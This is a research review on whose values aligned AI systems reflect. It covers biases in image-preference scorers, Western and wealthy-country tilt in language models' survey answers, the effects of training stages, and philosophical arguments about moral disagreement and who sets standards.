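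The researchers next edited 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and scored the results. Of these features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore (0.64), two versions of HPS (0.68 and 0.52) and a similar scorer called MPS (0.49). Its correlation with ImageReward's scores was only 0.30. ImageReward's raters were also given the instructions that put the least weight on personal taste, which fits the experiment with people. The LAION predictor showed no such pattern, so this bias probably comes from people's comparisons rather than from CLIP, which several of the scorers are built on.

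On real photographs, HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness was 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Even a modest correlation can have a large effect when a developer optimises a generator for the score. When asked for "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator produced faces that a separate model rated 0.15 out of 1 for attractiveness on average. After 20 steps of adjustment towards a higher HPS score, the average was 0.87. Mannering and colleagues could remove most of the link by subtracting an estimate of attractiveness from the scores, but that estimate comes from a dataset in which someone had already judged which faces were attractive.

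### Altered photographs and demographic groups

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested whether scorers give higher scores to lighter or darker skin. Xu took 210 real photographs of faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, changing nothing else. For the LAION predictor and PickScore, the original photograph scored close to the highest, and changes in either direction lowered the score. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered scores by a similar amount. Xu concludes that these scorers mainly respond to signs of alteration.

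The LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin in generated faces. In real faces it favoured lighter skin, and the preference was less than a sixth as large. An audit that used only generated faces would therefore have reached a different conclusion.

The title overstates the results. HPS and ImageReward did not clearly show the same pattern, and HPS still tended to favour slightly lighter versions of real faces. The method also compares each photograph only with altered copies of itself, so a scorer could penalise every alteration and still score one group's unaltered photographs higher than another's. Xu acknowledges that changing skin lightness is not the same as changing a person's apparent race.

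Abdel Magid and colleagues made that second comparison, using sets of generated images that differed mainly in the subject's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of white people highest. When the researchers adjusted images of Black people to raise either score, using prompts that did not mention race, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the results as white. Xu's warning about generated faces applies to these images too, so the size of the bias on real photographs remains uncertain. But such a large change in generated images is a problem in itself, because these scorers are used to help make them.

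### One standard of beauty

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training towards a general standard of beauty overrides what individual users want. A scorer learns what raters like on average, and selecting raters and pairs removes much of their disagreement. A generator trained to score highly then polishes pictures that a user wanted to be harsh, blurred or sad. Users who keep receiving the polished version may eventually adjust their taste to it, which the researchers call "reversed alignment".

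They tested the earlier steps by rewriting 300 ordinary prompts to ask for qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They gave each scorer the rewritten prompt and two images, one made from each version of the prompt. HPSv3 scored the image that matched the rewritten prompt higher only 38% of the time, which is less than chance. PickScore did so 85% of the time, ImageReward 76%, and an ordinary version of CLIP 91%, so the task wasn't too difficult for a small model. HPSv3 also scored a happy face above the angry one the prompt described in 81% of cases.

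HPSv3's score for Edvard Munch's *The Scream* is a more striking example but weaker evidence. The painting scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15. But HPSv3 learned from choices between images for the same prompt, which provide little information about how scores for different prompts compare. A fairer test used 2,928 deliberately unconventional photographs, each paired with a clean generated picture of the same content. HPSv3 scored both images against a prompt asking for the unconventional style and still gave the clean picture 5.9 points more on average.

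A generator has to choose some style when the user doesn't specify one, and there is a good case for a common default. Someone who asks only for a dog on a beach probably wants a clear, well-lit dog. The 80% agreement among HPSv3's artists suggests that a shared standard can often guide the choice of style. Guo, Qian and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, but they object when it keeps following them after the user has asked for something else.

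A generator can make polished pictures and still follow such requests. Google's Nano Banana makes conventionally attractive images, yet its HPSv3 scores fell by 9.4 points when the prompt asked for unconventional ones. Scores for DanceFlux, a generator trained heavily on HPS scores, fell by only 1.1 points, and about 64% of its images matched the unusual request no better than its ordinary images did. This is strong evidence that some training makes generators ignore instructions. The claim that users' own taste then changes is still untested.

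Users can override a default style more easily than the effects of filtering the training images. If a cut-off has removed most pictures of a tradition, asking for that tradition won't make up for the missing training. Taylor and colleagues therefore want developers to replace a single score of beauty with descriptive measures, such as how photorealistic an image is, and to state which qualities they have chosen. They don't call for unrestricted collection of more art from neglected groups, because artists may not want their work used.

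Other researchers are trying to predict each person's taste separately. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) collects individuals' ratings of art, fashion and landscapes for this purpose. Almost all its participants come from East Asia, and the paper leaves open whether the patterns it reports apply elsewhere.

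## Whether aligned models reflect human values

Few people would say that a score for pictures measures human values, since it reflects the taste of the people who rated them, but the phrase is used more freely about language models. *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, by Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, describes a research community that considers it imperative to "align AI technologies with human values". When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as having "human-level performance" on some difficult tests, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) responded with a paper titled *Which Humans?* Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had been careful not to claim that InstructGPT reflected human values in general.

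Someone who says that a model reflects human values could mean any of three things:

- **Matching.** The model answers questions about values as people answer them.
- **Approval.** The people affected by the model's conduct approve of it.
- **An independent standard.** The model's conduct is right by a standard that holds whatever people answer.

A model can match people's answers without winning their approval, and it can do both and still be wrong. If 70% of people in a country say that God is very important in their lives, a chatbot would match them by saying, 70% of the time, that God is very important in its own life. Many believers would find that absurd and would not approve. If most people in a country think a husband may sometimes beat his wife, a chatbot could match their answers and win their approval by agreeing, but it would be wrong.

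### Two early survey tests

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how closely an Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and a written constitution, matched public opinion in different countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew Research Center surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of percentages, so identical sets scored 1 and the score fell as they diverged.

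On average, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. But even the most similar country may not be very similar. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians chose it. If these were the only two answers, the model's similarity score would be about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia, on a scale from 0 to 1.

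Atari and colleagues treated OpenAI's GPT as one more country in the World Values Survey. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies the version as GPT-3.5. They sampled 1,000 answers from GPT to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and among the farthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with a measured cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between that distance and GPT's similarity to the country was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in GPT's similarity.

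The similarity scores correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both national income and the United Nations' index of human development. The pattern may therefore reflect wealth and schooling as much as Western culture. Although GPT was closest to Americans, it differed from every country in some respects. When the researchers reduced the survey to its main dimensions, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth.

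### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Atari has since repeated the test with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and told MacAndrew that the results were largely the same (*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, 2026).

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten survey questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese models. They placed the ten models that answered enough questions on the Inglehart–Welzel map with 88 countries. All ten fell on the self-expression side, but six were on the secular side of the other axis and four on the traditional side. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models given everyday prompts in English leaned toward both self-expression and secular values, and matched only 41% of human preference scores.

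*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists many tests in which models' answers resembled those of people in Western countries, but also one, based on a different questionnaire, in which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

Models might still adapt when they know where a user lives. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of country and language. The models' ordinary answers in English differed from people's answers by 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer four kinds of prompt brought the models' answers to people's. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

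| Model | Local language only | Told the user's country | Told to answer as a person from there | Asked to predict such a person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language barely improved three of the models' answers and made Qwen's slightly worse. Even the best result closed only about a fifth of the distance between a model's answers and those of a country's people. Some distance was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer and people in every country are divided. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the more popular answer is 0.4 away from that split.

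Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, which apparently contain more information about other countries than appears in their own answers. The improvement was largest on religion, gender roles and work, while trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a country brought later GPT models closer to 71–81% of countries but did not remove their Western default. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that automatically optimised prompts improved the average but still failed for some countries.

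A model prompted to answer as someone from a particular country may also produce a caricature. In surveys, about 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would respond, it assigned a probability of 74% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", although 42% of Russians had chosen the latter.

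### A poor likeness of Americans

Models can misjudge even the people their answers most resemble. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans did so for emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

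Bhattacharyya and colleagues told each model to answer as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, and sampled 190 answers to every question. All six models rated the connecting emotions higher for Americans, the opposite of what Americans had reported. When the models had to choose between two emotions instead of rating each one, only Gemini 2.5 Flash got the American pattern right. The researchers suggest that RLHF may contribute by training models to be warm towards users, but they did not test this.

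The models' answers also varied too little. The Americans' ratings were as varied as if they had used 4.9 points of the six-point scale equally often, compared with 2.8 for the models. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other but only 0.47 with people's. For Mexicans and Chileans, prompts in English gave more accurate answers than prompts in Spanish. Several of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, were small or old by 2026, so the leading models may do better.

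### Wording, order and tone

Survey answers reveal little about a model's values if they change with the format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

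Khan and colleagues also re-examined a study that had inferred models' preferences from forced choices between two outcomes. Its main findings did not hold up once a model could say that it was indifferent. Bigman and Gray had found a similar result in people, most of whom chose to treat men and women equally when the survey included that option.

Nguyen and Ahmad worded their instructions in 30 ways, using neutral, friendly and combative tones. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, as far as the distance between some countries, but moved one of the Qwen models by only 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually by only a point or so out of ten. For each model and question, the researchers calculated

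$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\text{spread across repeated runs} + \text{spread across wordings}}{\text{spread between models}}$$

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that a model's exact position on the map means little unless researchers first show that the measurement is reliable.

That conclusion is sound, but the formula compares the noise with differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the shared tilt was obvious. The 42% figure is a good reason not to rank models by culture, but a much weaker reason to doubt a tilt they all share.

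A separate problem is that two models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in any wording, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, would not answer the one about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that safety training tends to make models avoid the questions on which cultures differ most.

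The language of the question can matter too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that changing it makes a model more politically neutral on some topics and less neutral on others. The human survey data used for comparison also has a weakness. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' values in English and Russian, warns that the survey's value index does not measure quite the same thing in every cultural zone.

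### Where the tilt comes from

The tilt could come from training text, most of which is in English, or from later training on the judgments of raters, who were mostly North American for Durmus's model. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare models before and after the later training.

Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. However, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that alignment training created disparities in how models handle different countries' opinions and different dialects of English, although it improved their abilities in several languages.

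In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied two stages of this training separately. They trained four base models, which had learned only to continue text, first on example answers and then on preferences. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The example answers had a large and early effect. One dataset, of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points in a small Llama model. Another dataset left that share almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on a popular dataset did little to change the values set by the examples. In their own results, however, one method raised the share of supportive answers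 on climate change by 27 points.

The researchers attribute the generally weak effect of preference training to the candidate responses. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected responses express nearly the same values, so raters' choices contain little information about values. When the researchers built a dataset of responses with contrasting values, preference training did change the models' positions. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument for more varied candidate responses.

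*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models with their base versions. Each model was given invented incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and was asked which country had acted more justifiably. In six of the seven, training after the base version moved the answers in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. The largest change was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base version's preferences were equivalent to siding with China 46% of the time, compared with 95% for the finished version.

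The change in Qwen is hard to attribute to its original training text, but the wider pattern is less certain. If each model were equally likely to move either way, six or more of the seven would move as predicted about 6% of the time. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't bring out. Their results don't fully support their title, because the later training includes example answers as well as human preferences. Taking sides between countries also differs from having views on religion or family.

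This training also doesn't push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that it made Llama more likely to put personal preference above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms. It is still unclear how much the original training text contributes, because Bhatia and colleagues did not test it and the other experiments had conflicting results.

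### Whether people approve

None of these surveys measured approval. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judged replies, such as PRISM and OpenAI's public consultation. But someone who prefers one reply to another may find both unacceptable, or be content with either.

People may also not want a model's answers to match survey responses from their country. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should change its answers when it learns a user's country. A Kenyan who asks for advice may want it to take account of life in Kenya without wanting to hear what the average Kenyan thinks. Survey tests count a refusal to give an opinion on abortion as missing data, but many users might think a chatbot should refuse.

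A model's conduct affects people besides its users. In the daughter's dilemma, following one of the replies would leave the ill mother in paid care, but she has no say in which reply raters prefer. To test approval properly, a developer would have to ask people in the mother's position as well as the daughter's, show them how the model behaves across many conversations, and report the answers of minorities separately. Without such a test, the developer can say that certain raters preferred the model's replies, but not that the people affected approve of its conduct.

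### Human rights and closer matching

If models should also meet an independent standard, matching the views of more countries could make them worse. To investigate this, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave five older models questions from the World Values Survey. They had three models judge whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, and counted an answer as a violation if at least two judges agreed that it was.

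In the table, resemblance to WEIRD countries is the average of the researchers' five correlations, one for each letter of the acronym. The other columns show the share of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Resemblance to WEIRD countries | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
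| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That gap appears only when they are compared with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was just as WEIRD as GPT-4, yet it had about as many violations as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and more than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4 may have done best simply because it was the most capable of the five models.

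The judging was also unreliable. All three judges were also models being tested. They agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found one would be right about 86% of the time. One answer they counted as a violation was that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, which reports an abuse without approving of it.

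A developer can't always make a model match a population's answers and also uphold human rights, such as a woman's right to safety. In the survey, when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajikistan's answers would usually tell its Tajik users, including women whose husbands beat them, that wife-beating can be justified.

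Arzberger and colleagues note that critics have called the idea of human rights intrinsically Western. Zhou and colleagues reply that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, and that the regional charters share its commitment to dignity and equality. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948, so the later charters are better evidence of wide support, although they record what governments agreed to, not what their citizens thought. An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether it is right, just as germ theory was developed in Europe but is true everywhere.

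### What disagreement shows

Moral disagreement between cultures does not by itself show that no moral view is right. Doctors once disagreed about the cause of cholera, but it had a cause all along. Some people nevertheless conclude from findings like these that no moral view is right, and that a model should therefore adopt the values of whoever is using it. Their argument needs a further premise, for example that thoughtful and well-informed people would eventually agree if there were a right answer.

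A better version of the argument is about why people hold the views they do. Most people share the moral views of the society they grew up in, and a New Zealander who had grown up in Tajikistan would probably answer the survey differently. If upbringing fully explains a belief, its truth seems to play no part in the explanation. This is a good reason for people to be less confident about views they have never had to defend. But upbringing also explains why most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun, since few have checked. A belief should be judged by whether there are good reasons for it apart from habit. The pain and fear of a woman whose husband beats her are reasons against beating her that don't depend on where anyone grew up.

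A sceptic can answer that astronomers settle their disputes by observation, while no observation could show that cruelty is wrong. Philosophers still disagree about this. But the sceptic's argument requires moral disagreements that would remain if everyone knew the same facts and understood the question in the same way. Many disagreements between societies do not meet this condition, because they involve different beliefs about the facts. Yasawans, for example, may punish someone for an apparent accident because they doubt that it was one. Surveys seldom show which disagreements would remain.

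The argument is more convincing for taste than for harm. The Tsimane' who rate C with F sharp as highly as C with G hear the difference and don't mind it. Their preference harms nobody, and it is hard to see what they could be wrong about.

Even if no moral view were right, it would not follow that developers should match models to each country's values. "Respect every culture's values" is itself a moral principle, so it would not be right either. Plenty of people in every culture also reject it.

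A majority can also be wrong. If majority support were enough to make a practice right, a fall in support from 51% to 49% would make it wrong, even though the practice itself had not changed. Anyone who campaigned against it would have been mistaken until then. Someone would also have to decide which majority counts, since a view may have majority support in a village but not in the country or the world. On some questions, though, the right answer may be little more than what suits the people concerned. If most people in a country want a chatbot to address them formally, that is a good reason for it to do so.

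### Who chooses the standard

Even when a majority is mistaken, the developer isn't necessarily right, so a company that overrules most people in a country needs a better reason than its own confidence. Arzberger and colleagues warn that the people who rate responses or write the rating guidelines can end up imposing their own views on everyone else. They also show that people who agree on a value may disagree about what it requires. For example, fairness can mean doing the most for the worst off or treating similar cases alike. Similarly, a rule against hate speech doesn't determine whether "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" is hateful or a political opinion.

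Basing a model's principles on a respected document does not remove the need for judgment. Durmus and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained partly on principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, along with others that encouraged it to consider non-American perspectives. Its answers were still most similar to those of Americans and other Westerners.

Deferring to local rules also needs justification. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study that found major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. A developer who defends these refusals as respect for local norms may be wrong, because a government's rules about speech can differ from what its citizens want, and those citizens may be afraid to say so in a survey.

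Developers can justify a fixed standard most easily when the harm is severe and the people who suffer it object. The prohibition of wife-beating meets this test, and it has support outside Tajikistan and also inside, where 23% answered "never". A developer could publish its reasons and invite people there to challenge them. But neither reply to the daughter's question violates anyone's rights, and thoughtful people in the same family could disagree about which to give. A developer would find it much harder to justify training its model to give one of those replies to everyone in the world.
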